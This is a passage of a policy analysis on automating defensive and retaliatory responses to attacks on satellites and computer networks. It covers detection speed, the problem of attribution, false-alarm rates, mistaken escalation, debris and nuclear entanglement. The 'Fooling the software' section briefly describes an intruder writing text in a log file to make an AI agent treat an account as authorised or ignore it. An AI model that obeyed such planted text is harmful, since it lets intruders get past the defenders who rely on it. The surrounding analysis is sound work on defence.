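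An intruder usually has to move through the network between preparing an attack and doing damage. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to reach a second machine after entering the network. It reported that the average for criminal intrusions fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest time fell from 51 seconds to 27 seconds. Defenders often take far longer to notice a break-in. Mandiant, another security company, reported a median of 11 days in 2024. Both companies sell protection against intruders and draw on their own cases, so the figures may not hold for military networks.

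An analyst can deal with an intruder in 29 minutes if the alert arrives promptly, but not in 27 seconds. The eleven days Mandiant found are mostly due to slow detection, and giving software more authority to respond would not help until the software detected the intruder.

Network defenders are more likely to be delayed by their own organisation than by waiting for a ground station to come into view, which they seldom have to do. Lohn notes that staff may need permission to stop a program or wipe a machine, and that their superiors can delegate such decisions in advance. Larger operations are harder to speed up because the people with a stake in them want different things and have not always said what. Even if a machine could choose a target immediately, someone would still have to find out what those people want. Lohn concludes that the pace of operations depends more on "brazenness and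 willingness to delegate".

### Interceptors against missiles in their first minutes

The strongest pressure to delegate comes from space-based interceptors, proposed weapons that would shoot at ballistic missiles from orbit. They would try to hit a missile during its boost phase, the roughly three to five minutes when its engines burn. The missile is then bright and easy to see, and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys.

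If a missile burns for 180 seconds, sensors need 60 seconds to detect it and project its path, and an interceptor flying at 5 km per second needs 100 seconds to cover 500 km, then 20 seconds remain for a decision. An officer could do little in that time except agree with the computer. Hesitating could let a nuclear warhead through, while firing by mistake could destroy another country's satellite launch or test missile. A government might instead have a commander switch the system on when a crisis begins, but the commander would then be approving interceptions before any missile had been detected.

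These interceptors could also leave other satellite owners less time to respond. An interceptor that can cover 500 km in under two minutes could presumably hit many satellites in low Earth orbit, with less warning than a missile launched from the ground would give. A country that feared this might want to automate the defence of its satellites, or plan to destroy the interceptors first.

No country appears to have put a missile interceptor into orbit yet. President Trump ordered work on space-based interceptors in January 2025, as part of the missile-defence programme now called Golden Dome, and the Space Force began awarding prototype contracts that November. Prototype missile defences are due by 2028.

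### When speed prevents an attack and when it prevents a check

A fast defence can make war less likely. If satellites can dodge in time, or a network can cut off an infected machine before the malware spreads, an enemy gains less by striking first. The defender is also less afraid of losing everything, so it has less reason to strike early.

Commanders can wait for better information if their constellation can keep working after losing a few satellites. Burdette (2025), in *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space*, argues that analysts worry too much about whether an individual satellite can survive and too little about whether a whole constellation can keep working after losses. To disable a constellation, an attacker needs enough weapons of the right kinds and has to use them quickly enough to affect the fighting on Earth. Destroying one satellite might take ten minutes, but disabling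 a constellation of hundreds would probably take much longer.

Burdette studies a war over Taiwan and excludes missile warning, so his optimism may not apply to early-warning satellites, where losing even a few could matter a great deal. He also expects China's growing constellations to become harder to disable, so the United States would gain less from striking them first.

According to Horowitz and colleagues, software that quickly sorts through sensor data could also help by giving people more time to decide and showing leaders that no surprise attack is under way. An opponent who knows leaders have this software has less to gain from a surprise attack.

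Speed becomes dangerous when each side fears that the other will act before it can respond. Horowitz and colleagues cite Thomas Schelling's phrase "premium on haste", meaning the advantage of being first to attack. They suggest that faster automated reactions might deter an attack and buy time if only one side has them, but do harm if both do. Each side's faster system leaves the other less time to respond, which gives both reason to delegate more decisions. A state that fears losing quickly may raise its alert level, hand authority to local commanders or adopt plans to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues are mainly concerned with nuclear escalation, but satellites that support nuclear forces could create the same fear.

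A fast response also leaves no time to catch a mistake. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the system's warnings used the words "launch" and "missile strike" when its sensors had detected only a flash. They suggest that such a system should show what it has measured, even though a person then needs extra time to interpret it. In orbit, there would be time for this during a two-day drift, but much less with a missile eight minutes away.

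Defensive software can also spread its own mistakes quickly. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers, grounding airlines and disrupting businesses in many industries. Lohn cites the incident as an example of why defenders need reliability. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but millions of machines had already installed it. Security companies distribute updates quickly because attackers can exploit any delay, but a slower release would have given someone a chance to notice the crashes.

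Even a harmless automatic dodge can help an opponent. Suess thinks Russia may partly have wanted to frighten ICEYE's operators into moving their satellite, which would have used up fuel and changed the area it covered. ICEYE-X36 does not appear to have moved. It weighs less than 100 kg and probably carries little fuel, so a rule that made it move away from every approaching satellite could have let Russia drain its fuel without attacking it. The operators had months to consider this, and an automatic response would have wasted that time.

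The need for speed most easily justifies delegating decisions to AI for immediate self-protection, such as closing a shutter, isolating an infected computer or dodging a missile when no command could arrive in time. These responses are useless if they come too late, and their direct effects usually stay within the defender's own systems. Retaliation can normally wait, because destroying an enemy's satellite does not restore the one already lost, and the threat to retaliate can still deter even if the retaliation would come a week later.

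One exception is a state that fears the attack will destroy the weapons or communications it needs to retaliate. It could automate its response, but it could also protect or duplicate those systems so that its leaders can wait. The other exception, a counterattack meant to stop an attack in progress, is harder to classify. Bombing a jammer or disabling a server that controls malware protects the defender and is less useful if delayed, but it also strikes equipment that may be in another country or belong to someone uninvolved. A commander who automates such a defence accepts that the software may strike before anyone has established who is responsible.

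## Can an attack on a satellite be told from an accident?

Investigators can sometimes rule out an attack on a satellite within days, but in other cases they are still weighing two explanations months later. They have to establish what happened, who did it and what that party intended. The last two questions need different evidence, and an investigator can have plenty for one and none for the other. People often combine the questions, however. Clinton Clark of ExoAnalytic, a company that tracks satellites with telescopes, writes in Via Satellite that attribution means identifying both the actor and the actor's intent.

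In 2019 the communications satellite Intelsat 29e failed, and a review board could not determine what had happened to it. In October 2026, anyone with an internet connection could follow a Russian military satellite as it approached ICEYE-X36. The Russian satellite's movements and owner were clear, but experts disagreed about the purpose of the approach.

### One symptom, several causes

Operators usually first notice trouble in a satellite's telemetry, the readings it sends to the ground, but very different events can produce the same readings.

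| What the operator notices | Possible harmless causes | Possible hostile causes |
|---|---|---|
| The satellite goes silent | Computer crash, power failure, solar storm | Cyberattack, microwave weapon, physical strike |
| Power drops | Broken wiring, stuck solar array, radiation damage | Damage from a laser or projectile |
| The satellite starts to spin or drift | Fuel leak, faulty thruster, debris impact | False commands, a push from another satellite |
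| The signal becomes noisy | Badly aimed dish on the ground, solar activity | Jamming |
| Fragments appear | Exploding battery or fuel tank, debris impact | Missile or co-orbital weapon |

A satellite can lose power for many innocent reasons. Lao (2024) uses an anomaly database from the Aerospace Corporation to sort solar-array problems into categories such as cracked cells, wiring faults, failed deployments and damage from the space environment, with no category for attacks. The most common problems vary by orbit, so an operator can use a record like this to decide what to check first.

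Intelsat 29e shows that the first diagnosis of a satellite failure can be wrong. The satellite got into trouble on 7 April 2019, and eleven days later Intelsat (2019) announced that damage to the propulsion system had caused a fuel leak. Seradata's *Intelsat 29e was killed by power failure not fuel leak* (2019) reported that this was incorrect. Spaceflight Now's *Investigators conclude external forces killed an Intelsat satellite in April* (2019) reported that the review board had narrowed the cause to two possibilities by the end of July. Either solar activity had set off an electrical discharge in a satellite with flawed wiring, or a micrometeoroid had hit it. After nearly four months, the owner and the manufacturer still could not tell whether anything had struck the satellite, even though they had its design drawings and telemetry.

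Investigators had even less evidence about MethaneSAT, which measured methane emissions until it stopped responding in June 2025. The *MethaneSAT Anomaly Investigation Report*, from MBIE, the New Zealand ministry that oversees the country's space work, lists three likely contributors: a failed circuit board, a failed component where two subsystems meet, or a thruster fault that sent too much current through the satellite. The investigators had too little data to rank them. They thought an impact from debris or a micrometeoroid very unlikely, but could not rule it out. That conclusion is reasonable in peacetime, but a minister would find it hard to accept in the first days of a war because it leaves open the possibility of an outside cause.

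Investigators usually can't collect the wreckage of a satellite as they can that of an aircraft, because it stays in orbit or burns up in the atmosphere. Telemetry also tends to stop at about the time of the failure, when investigators most need it. From the ground, a satellite in GEO normally appears only as a point of light, and its flicker can reveal a tumble but not a small hole. Another satellite can take close-up pictures if one is in the right place, but sending one is a proximity operation and may itself cause alarm.

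Even good pictures of the damage may not be enough to establish its cause. In December 2022, a Soyuz capsule docked to the International Space Station sprayed its coolant into space. Cameras filmed a small hole, and Russia blamed a micrometeoroid. Two months later, a Russian cargo ship at the station also lost its coolant, which led some observers to suspect a manufacturing fault. Nobody could examine the damaged parts of either craft because they burned up on the way down.

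A fault can also make a satellite behave like an attacker. In April 2010 another Intelsat satellite, Galaxy 15, stopped responding to commands but kept transmitting. It drifted along GEO for about eight months, passing other companies' satellites and threatening to interfere with their signals, until its operators regained control. Intelsat warned the other companies and worked with them. If a rival military had owned Galaxy 15 and said nothing, those companies could easily have taken it for a jammer.

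### The break-up of Intelsat 33E

Intelsat 33E broke up in GEO on 19 October 2024. Intelsat (2024) declared it a total loss two days later and said it was working with the manufacturer, Boeing, and with government agencies. De Selding reports in *Boeing* that the US Space Force first identified about 20 pieces and soon about 40. Clark puts the eventual number of trackable fragments in the hundreds, more than any single satellite had previously released in GEO. A successful attack could have looked much the same.

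There were reasons to suspect a fault. *Boeing-built communications satellite breaks up in orbit* reports that propulsion trouble had already cut the satellite's expected life from 15 years to 12.5. Intelsat 29e, an earlier satellite of the same Boeing model, had also failed suddenly. Clark writes that several observation sites tracked the fragments for days and that "we confirmed there was no adversary involvement".

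He doesn't explain how, and his company sells this kind of tracking. The conclusion about weapons is still believable, because a missile or an attacking satellite would have had to cross a lot of closely watched sky to get there. Telescope observations are much weaker evidence against a cyberattack, because telescopes can't detect a hacker sending a satellite a harmful command.

### Approaches in plain view

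Russia undisputedly owns the two Luch satellites, which it launched in 2014 and 2023. The first parked near more than two dozen commercial communications satellites in GEO, for weeks or months at a time, according to The Space Review. In August 2024 it came within 2 km of Intelsat 37e, and the second has been within 3 km of Intelsat 1002. Bart Hendrickx, an independent researcher, argues in Meduza's *From Cold War interceptors to Ukraine* (2026) that Russian officials took the name Luch from an unrelated series of relay satellites to hide what these two do.

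European officials believe that the two Russian satellites sat inside the narrow beams linking European satellites to the ground, where they could eavesdrop. In Kyiv Post's *Russian Spacecraft Suspected of Intercepting, Shadowing European Satellites*, Major General Michael Traut, the head of Germany's military space command, said that both were suspected of "signals intelligence business". Many of the European satellites are old and receive their commands unencrypted. Russia could record those commands and later imitate them to interfere with a satellite. The same recordings would therefore be useful for both espionage and sabotage, and Russia would not have to decide between the two when making them.

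Chinese proximity operations in GEO can be just as hard to interpret. In mid-2025 two Chinese satellites, SJ-21 and SJ-25, met and appeared to dock. SJ-21 had towed away a dead navigation satellite three years earlier. Observers took the meeting for a refuelling test, partly because China had said at launch that SJ-25 would test refuelling. American inspection satellites moved closer to watch, and an analyst in Beijing could reasonably have wondered whether they had another purpose.

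When four Russian satellites matched the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36 in May 2026, experts at first disagreed even about whether the approach was deliberate. Meduza consulted several experts. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell said that many satellites use that altitude, and that a satellite tracking another would hold a steady distance of no more than a few hundred kilometres, which the Russian satellites did not do. Marco Langbroek, who tracks spy satellites, said that ICEYE had more than 40 satellites, so a Russian one could end up near one of them by chance. Hendrickx also thought coincidence more likely. Greg Gillinger, a space intelligence specialist, disagreed, stressing how much fuel the Russians had spent. "My assumption is that you don't do this by accident," he told Supercluster.

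Both sides had sensible arguments, and deciding between them required more evidence, which came in October when Cosmos 2612 moved closer. The tracking company LeoLabs said on 16 October that the approach appeared deliberate, and Langbroek now called it "very worrisome", according to Meduza's *Russian military satellite comes dangerously close to a radar satellite* (2026).

Analysts still disagree about the purpose of the approach, though several of their explanations could be true together. In June, Suess had thought interception or jamming most likely. Space Scout's *Russian Military Satellite Flies Within Kilometer of American Satellite Supporting Ukrainian Military* (2026) treats the approach as a probable demonstration that Russia could deliver a weapon to a Western satellite. Georgy Trishkin, a launch analyst, thinks Russia wanted the target to use up its fuel evading the Russian satellite.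 An expert quoted by Wall (2026) in *Russian satellite plays 'cat-and-mouse' with a commercial US spacecraft* saw a show of military prowess that Ukraine could not answer. Another expert, quoted by Eckel in *Star Wars*, saw potential hostile intent but thought Russia was probably signalling.

Some of the basic facts are also uncertain. Orbital Radar's *COSMOS 2612 ⟷ ICEYE-X36* (2026) gives a closest distance of 26 metres, a widely repeated figure, but Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* says only that it was under a kilometre. Publicly available orbits can be wrong by a kilometre or so, which makes 26 metres look too precise. The difference would matter much more for grabbing a satellite than for listening to one. As of late October, Space Scout did not know whether ICEYE-X36 was still working normally.

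It is also unclear whose satellite Russia approached. A Finnish company owns ICEYE-X36, the United States registered it, and a Ukrainian official would not confirm that Ukraine uses it. Suess identifies it as the satellite that Ukrainians paid for with donations in 2022, but it reached orbit only in March 2024, so at most it has taken over that satellite's role. Observers on the ground could not tell whether Russia meant to threaten Ukraine's war effort, test American resolve or warn Finnish business.

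### China's complaint about Starlink

In December 2021 China told the United Nations that its space station had needed to dodge Starlink satellites twice that year while astronauts were on board. By late June, one of the satellites had descended from about 555 km to about 382 km, close to the station's altitude, and the station moved out of its way on 1 July. In October, the other satellite was manoeuvring continuously. China complained that it could not predict the satellite's orbit well enough to rule out a collision because it did not know the manoeuvring strategy.

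The United States replied in January 2022 that it had found no significant probability of collision in either case, and would have warned China directly if it had. Neither government called the encounters an attack, but they disagreed about whether there had been any danger. A crew's safety probably justifies moving at a lower risk of collision than a company would for one of its thousands of satellites, so both sides may have acted reasonably by their own standards.

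Starlink satellites use software to avoid collisions automatically, but it is unclear whether it played any part here. A safe automatic manoeuvre can still be hard for others to interpret, because they see the movement but not the calculation behind it. Translation may add to the confusion. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega distinguish space security, which concerns deliberate threats, from space safety, which concerns accidents, and note that some languages, including Chinese, use one word for both.

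### Evidence on a network

Investigators of a cyberattack usually have more to examine. They can copy an infected disk, run the malware on an isolated machine and send a sample to colleagues. Login records may show when the intruder arrived, which accounts they used and where the stolen data went. After the Viasat operation, investigators could take apart the disabled modems because these were on the ground. Within five weeks, the security company SentinelOne had published an analysis of the malware that probably wiped them. If the hackers had disabled the satellite's own computer, much of that evidence would have been out of reach.

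But intruders can delete logs and plant evidence. Malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had copied a telltale piece of data from North Korean malware into the Olympic malware, where it didn't match the rest of the program. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack more than two and a half years later.

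A satellite's owner has fewer ways to carry out a false flag like this, because other countries can generally see the launch and track the satellite afterwards. When Russia's Kosmos-2542 released a smaller satellite in 2019, trackers could link the new object to Kosmos-2542. It is therefore often easier to identify who is behind an approaching satellite than who is behind a network intrusion. This advantage disappears if a satellite goes silent with nothing nearby.

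Intent is hard to establish in both space and cyberspace. On a network, spies and saboteurs prepare in much the same way, so investigators look at the choice of target. In February 2024, American agencies concluded that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon were preparing to disrupt power, water and transport systems in a crisis. The agencies concluded this partly because some of these systems held little worth spying on. China denied involvement.

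This kind of inference can be wrong, and Hendrickx and Suess drew opposite views of the danger from almost the same premise. Hendrickx argued in June that nobody would need to inspect ICEYE-X36 because its design was public, so the Russian satellites had probably arrived by chance. Suess agreed that photographing it would reveal little, but concluded that Russia more likely wanted to intercept or jam its data.

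### How often an alarm is right

Suppose software classifies events such as unexpected manoeuvres and lost signals as hostile or harmless. It catches 99 per cent of the hostile events and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented and probably generous. How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how common hostile events are.

If 1 event in 1,000 is hostile, 100,000 events will include 100 hostile ones and 99,900 harmless ones. The software flags 99 of the first group and 999 of the second. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are right, or about 9 per cent. If 1 event in 10 is hostile, the same software flags 9,900 hostile events and 900 harmless ones, and about 92 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, if a share *r* of all events is hostile, the chance that an alarm is right is:

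0.99*r* / (0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*))

Officers have to estimate *r* because nobody can look it up. In a quiet month, an officer might assume 1 in 1,000 and respond to an alarm by looking for a glitch. After an ultimatum or a clash at sea, the same officer might assume 1 in 10 and treat an identical alarm as near proof of an attack. That is reasonable if hostile events really have become a hundred times more common. But if the rate is still 1 in 1,000, the officer will be about 92 per cent confident that an alarm means an attack, when only about 9 per cent of such alarms do. A government can also make the opposite mistake and keep its peacetime estimate when a real attack comes.

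In a crisis, operators may also move satellites as a precaution, which creates more unusual but harmless events for the software to flag. Commanders may want the software to be more sensitive. Suppose they adjust it to catch 99.9 per cent of hostile events, and it now flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. Even if 1 event in 10 is hostile, only about 69 per cent of its alarms are for hostile events.

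Something similar happened in American air defence in early 2023. *Decision Support Systems for Critical Space Infrastructure Assets* (Brown, Ciesielski and Chand, 2023) notes that the US government reported a Chinese surveillance balloon heading for American airspace but did not flag the report as urgent. The balloon crossed the country before a fighter shot it down on 4 February. The air-defence command then adjusted its radars to detect smaller and slower objects, and fighters shot down three more objects over three days the following week. President Biden later said these had most likely belonged to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

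The same calculation applies to cyber defence, where there are far more events. If a large network logs 10 million events in a day and its software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, analysts receive about 100,000 false alarms. The software must have a much lower false-alarm rate or combine several weak signs before it alerts anyone.

Network defenders can test their detectors against many confirmed attacks, but nobody has a comparable collection for space. A detector that catches all of 20 known hostile events could still miss up to 14 per cent of such events, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that it catches at least 99 per cent would require about 300 events without a miss. Engineers can simulate attacks, but the simulations include only the attacks they have thought of.

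The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. Many events are harmless, but someone has to confirm that they were, and it is unclear how to label Intelsat 29e or a decade of visits by Luch. If 1 event in 1,000 is hostile and the software wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless events instead of 1 per cent, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 9 per cent to under 5 per cent.

### Fooling the software

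These calculations assume that hostile events are like those in the test. An opponent who can guess what the software looks for will try to avoid it. In GEO, an attacker could hide its first moves among the small burns that satellites routinely make to hold position. In LEO, it could let the Earth's bulge turn its orbit, as happened with Cosmos 2612 in the spring of 2026. A program that looked only for engine burns would detect nothing while the orbit turned.

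An opponent could gradually change what the software classifies as normal. If a program learns from recent behaviour, a hundred harmless visits by an inspector satellite may lead it to classify the next one as normal, even if that one is hostile. People, too, learn to ignore visits that have repeatedly proved harmless. An opponent could also trigger false alarms on purpose until the operators make the software less sensitive or switch it off.

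Attackers could also tamper with the data. Someone who breaks into a tracking database could alter recorded orbits or relabel past events before a program trains on them. With access to a control system, an attacker could falsify live readings. The Stuxnet malware did this around 2010, showing operators normal readings recorded earlier while it damaged Iranian centrifuges. False telemetry might hide an attack on a satellite or make a healthy satellite look damaged.

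Machine-learning systems can also make mistakes that a person would not. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier read it as a speed-limit sign. A satellite's owner might likewise try to alter its reflections so that software took it for a different model, though this is speculation. An intruder may also be able to fool an AI agent that reads text by writing in a log file that an account is authorised, or that the agent should ignore it.

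Tracking data can be wrong without anyone intending it. If a radar misses one of a satellite's passes, an ordinary manoeuvre may show up later as an unexplained jump in its orbit.

### What better sensors and AI can settle

Clark thinks most of this ambiguity comes from slow and patchy observation. He calls attribution "a tempo problem", because an adversary who can act and reset before anyone notices will escape blame. He argues that continuous tracking could let governments respond to manoeuvres within hours and judge intent as well as location. Brown and colleagues want AI to combine radio, optical and other measurements and give decision-makers the probability of each explanation.

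A second detector can help establish what happened. In the earlier example, where 1 event in 1,000 was hostile, a single alarm was right about 9 per cent of the time. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the chance that the event is hostile rises to about 91 per cent. A telescope that sees a satellite tumbling and a radio receiver that picks up a jammer might have nearly unrelated errors. Two programs that use the same tracking database would not, because one bad entry could cause errors in both. A solar storm could also disrupt several kinds of sensor at once.

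An onboard laser sensor or microphone-like impact detector could also distinguish causes that look the same in ordinary telemetry. Photographs from orbit could too. One taken by the imaging company Vantor shows Cosmos 2612 just over a kilometre from ICEYE-X36.

More frequent tracking and receivers in orbit can help identify who was responsible for an attack in space. Tracking makes it harder to lose a satellite between observations, and the receivers can help locate a jammer on the ground. The gain for cyber attribution is less certain. AI can quickly compare a new piece of malware with thousands of old ones, but it can also help a hacker imitate another group's style.

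Intent is the hardest part to establish. Sensors can show that an approach is deliberate, and sometimes that the satellite carries an arm or a large antenna, but they cannot detect a decision that a government has not yet made. A program trained on past approaches would have little basis for recognising one that will cause damage, because many of those in its training data ended without any known damage. Intercepted orders or a well-placed spy might reveal more. Prior notification of close approaches might also help, because an unannounced one would then stand out.

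Waiting can also help, though a suspect satellite may move closer in the meantime. In June, Hendrickx advised watching the Russian satellites over the following days and weeks to see whether they had anything to do with ICEYE-X36. By mid-October, their behaviour had shown that they did. *What's Up With That Russian Spacecraft Closing in on Finland Radar Satellite?* (David, 2026) reports Hendrickx's new estimate that Cosmos 2612 was about 1.5 km from ICEYE-X36 and getting closer.

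## What follows if an automated response is wrong or excessive?

An automated response is wrong if there was no attack, or if it hits someone who had nothing to do with the attack. It is excessive if the attack was real but the response does far more harm than the attack did. In either case, the targeted government will judge the response by what it knows. Suppose American software jams a Chinese satellite in answer to an attack that never happened. Officials in Beijing know that China did nothing, so they have no reason to see the jamming as a response and will probably treat it as the first attack.

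Raju, writing for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, proposes four parameters for judging how escalatory an attack on a space system is. The target is the system under attack, and attacks on systems that support nuclear forces are the most dangerous. The capability is the means of attack, which may be routine, unprecedented or illegal. The effect is what happens to the system and how long it lasts. The consequences are the harm to civilians and the environment, in orbit or on Earth. Raju does not weight the parameters and expects the degree of escalation to vary with the countries involved and their relations. Analysts can use the parameters to rank mistakes roughly, but not to predict what a government will do.

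| Mistaken response | Target | Capability | Effect | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite dodges an attacker that isn't there | None, unless the new path leads towards another satellite | Ordinary thrusters | Lost fuel and an unexpected orbit | Slight, barring a collision |
| A jammer blocks a satellite signal for an hour | Everyone who uses the signal | Common in war | Ends when the jammer stops | Possible danger to aircraft and other civilian users |
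| A weapon disables a satellite | The satellite and every mission it supports | Unprecedented if physical | Permanent | Lost services, perhaps debris |
| A cyberattack shuts down a ground station | Equipment on a country's territory | Common, with unsettled law | Hours to months | Possible spread to other customers |

### Four mistaken responses

A mistaken dodge does the least harm. A 500 kg satellite with chemical thrusters needs only about 0.2 kg of propellant to change its speed by 1 metre per second, so its owner can tolerate a few false alarms. A bigger problem is that other countries may lose track of the satellite. At an altitude of 550 km, a forward burn of that size raises the orbit's average height by about 1.8 km. The satellite then falls about 17 km further behind its predicted position each orbit, or about 260 km in a day. A rival's trackers might look in the predicted position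 and find nothing. If they next spot the satellite approaching one that relays nuclear orders, they have good reason for alarm, as in Raju's example of an unannounced approach.

Mistaken jamming is more serious but easy to stop. Armed forces already put up with so much jamming that an extra hour might pass unnoticed, but even a short interruption could leave a patrol unable to call for support. Civilians may be less able to ignore it. Interference with satellite navigation closed civilian air routes in Estonia in 2024, and power grids increasingly rely on precise time signals from navigation satellites. Automation could also prolong the jamming. If each side's software jams whenever it detects jamming, one false alarm could set off both systems, and each would then be responding to real interference.

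Disabling a satellite is permanent, and a replacement can take years to build and launch. A laser might disable one without creating debris, but the dead satellite can no longer steer clear of others. Raju gives several reasons to expect a stronger reaction to a physical strike. The UN Charter prohibits it as a use of force, and no government has experience responding to one. If the weapon is a missile, the other side may take the strike as a demonstration of missile defence, since the technologies overlap. That could worry its nuclear planners even if the satellite had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

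The outcome of a cyber counterattack on a ground station is probably the hardest to predict. The station may belong to a company with customers in many countries, and it may be in a country outside the conflict. Russia's 2022 operation against Viasat disrupted communications in Ukraine but also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems afterward. If a station controls satellites, shutting it down may also prevent operators from steering them away from collisions.

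A response to a real attack most easily becomes excessive when it uses a different kind of weapon from the attack. Answering jamming with similar jamming changes little, but destroying a satellite in response makes the capability used, its effect and its consequences all more serious at once.

### Has any state destroyed another's satellite?

Raju stated in February 2025 that no state had ever physically struck another's space system. That still appears to be true of satellites as of 5 December 2026. Secure World Foundation, covering events up to 28 February 2026, found that no destructive counterspace weapon was in use in active conflicts.

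Since then, China has reportedly tested a weapon in orbit. AsiaOne's *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites three anonymous sources who said that in late October the satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile that China had launched from Earth. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. An earlier Reuters story, The Straits Times' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026), reports that the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. If the sources are right, China already has an experimental missile interceptor in orbit. American officials also see it as a threat to their satellites, although this test targeted China's own missile.

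In February 2009, Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, accidentally hit and destroyed Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, about 790 km above Siberia. Neither government treated the collision as an attack. This is mildly reassuring, but it happened in peacetime, and nobody could have been steering the Russian satellite.

### Debris

Debris from a destroyed satellite can do harm long after the crisis ends. CSET estimates that a 10-centimetre fragment at orbital speed has as much energy as several kilograms of TNT. Much smaller pieces are also dangerous, and nobody can track most of them. In 2016, something probably no larger than a fleck of paint chipped a window on the International Space Station.

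The fragments soon spread around the Earth because their orbits differ slightly. Suppose a weapon destroys a satellite at 550 km and throws a fragment into an orbit that averages 100 km higher. With each orbit, the fragment falls about 940 km further behind where the satellite would have been, and in about three days it is a full lap behind. The fragments form a ring that threatens any satellite crossing it, including the attacker's own.

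How long debris stays in orbit depends mainly on altitude, because the thin upper atmosphere drags fragments down. According to NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, debris below 600 km normally falls back within several years. At 800 km it often takes centuries, and above 1,000 km it normally takes a thousand years or more. In GEO there is practically no air to bring it down.

In past weapon tests, debris created at higher altitudes has stayed in orbit longer. India destroyed one of its satellites at about 280 km in 2019, and the last tracked fragments came down within about three years. Russia's 2021 test, at about 480 km, created more than 1,500 trackable pieces and forced the space station's crew, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules. Most of those pieces burned up within two years. China's 2007 test, at about 860 km, produced more than 3,000 pieces, and most are still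 in orbit.

Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025) counted 6,851 catalogued pieces of debris from American, Russian, Chinese and Indian anti-satellite tests, of which 2,920 remained in orbit. A year later, Secure World Foundation (2026) counted 2,773 still in orbit, a fall of only about 5 per cent. Governments can apologise for a mistaken strike and pay for the satellite, but they have no practical way to collect thousands of fragments.

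### Malware that nobody can call back

Technicians can often restore a computer from a backup after a cyberattack, but the NotPetya attack of June 2017 was much harder to undo. The malware used leaked American hacking tools and also took passwords from each computer's memory, which let it spread even to machines with the latest security updates. It scrambled the disks of infected computers and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the malware kept no key that could recover the data.

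NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through the networks of companies that did business there. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It could rebuild its network only because a power cut had kept one machine in Ghana offline, which preserved a copy of a crucial database. The drug company Merck lost so much production that it borrowed vaccine from an American government stockpile. The malware also reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

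This was a planned attack, and no automated counterattack is publicly known to have spread this way. But a counterattack that copied itself from machine to machine would be just as hard to stop once someone noticed the error. Its designers could make it check for a particular target before doing damage, though this precaution depends on having identified the target correctly. Stuxnet made such a check and left unharmed most of the many thousands of other computers it infected.

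Debris usually lasts longer than the damage from malware. After a malware attack, Maersk had most of its network running again in about ten days. But malware can reach hospitals, ports and factories within hours, while most debris never hits anything. A mistake in cyberspace can therefore be at least as harmful as one in space.

### Satellites that serve nuclear forces

A limited mistake could be far more dangerous because some military systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap known as entanglement. The infrared satellites that warn the United States of nuclear attack also help conventional missile defences protect bases and ships. American AEHF communications satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces.

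James Acton set out the danger in *Escalation through Entanglement*, a 2018 article in the journal International Security. In a conventional war, China or Russia would have good military reasons to attack American warning satellites, because this would help their conventional missiles get through. Acton describes three ways in which such an attack could lead to nuclear war:

- American leaders could misread it as preparation for a nuclear strike, since an attacker planning one would also want to blind them.
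- They could fear losing their ability to limit the damage of a nuclear war, for example by intercepting missiles, and feel pressure to act while they still had it.
- They could fear for the survival of their nuclear forces or the links to them, and consider using the weapons before it was too late.

An attack could lead to nuclear war even if the attacker did not want one. This could happen with an automated response if its designers ranked targets only by their value in conventional fighting, because missile-warning satellites would rank high. The United States said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to major non-nuclear attacks on its warning systems.

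Russia made a similar threat in the nuclear doctrine it published in November 2024. Raju takes the doctrine to mean that Russia could use nuclear weapons after an attack on its early-warning radars or satellites. The clause covers action against critical state or military sites if disabling them would disrupt a nuclear response. It does not specify the means of attack or require hostile intent, so in principle a mistaken cyberattack could qualify. The doctrine permits but does not require nuclear use in these conditions, and Russia has obvious reasons to make its threats sound broad.

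The one partial test of how Russia behaves came in May 2024, when Ukraine used drones to attack two radars in Russia's nuclear warning system. American officials were worried enough to caution Kyiv. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none, so Moscow had little reason to read the attacks as the start of a nuclear strike. Moscow would find the same damage much harder to dismiss if American software caused it.

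Russia's planning history also makes the United States more likely to misread an incident. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) finds that Soviet and Russian planners have treated destroying American satellites as part of their broader nuclear war plan. American officers who know this might take the sudden loss of several satellites as the first stage of that plan, even if the cause was a limited Russian counterattack or a software error.

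A cyber intrusion into a nuclear command system raises the same problem, and it may be harder to assess than a damaged satellite. A counterattack that follows a hacker through a military network could enter such a system even if no commander chose it as a target. Defenders who found the counterattack's code would have to consider whether their orders would still get through. They could disconnect the affected computers, but that might weaken the links they were trying to protect.

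The defenders may also never find the damage from a cyberattack. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued in 2017 that a state that has secretly disabled an enemy's nuclear command system can't say so, because the enemy would then repair it. The attacker becomes bolder, while the enemy still trusts its deterrent and sees no reason to back down. Neither can accurately judge what would happen if the crisis got worse. When a satellite is destroyed, by contrast, both sides usually know that it is gone.

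### The suspected Russian nuclear weapon

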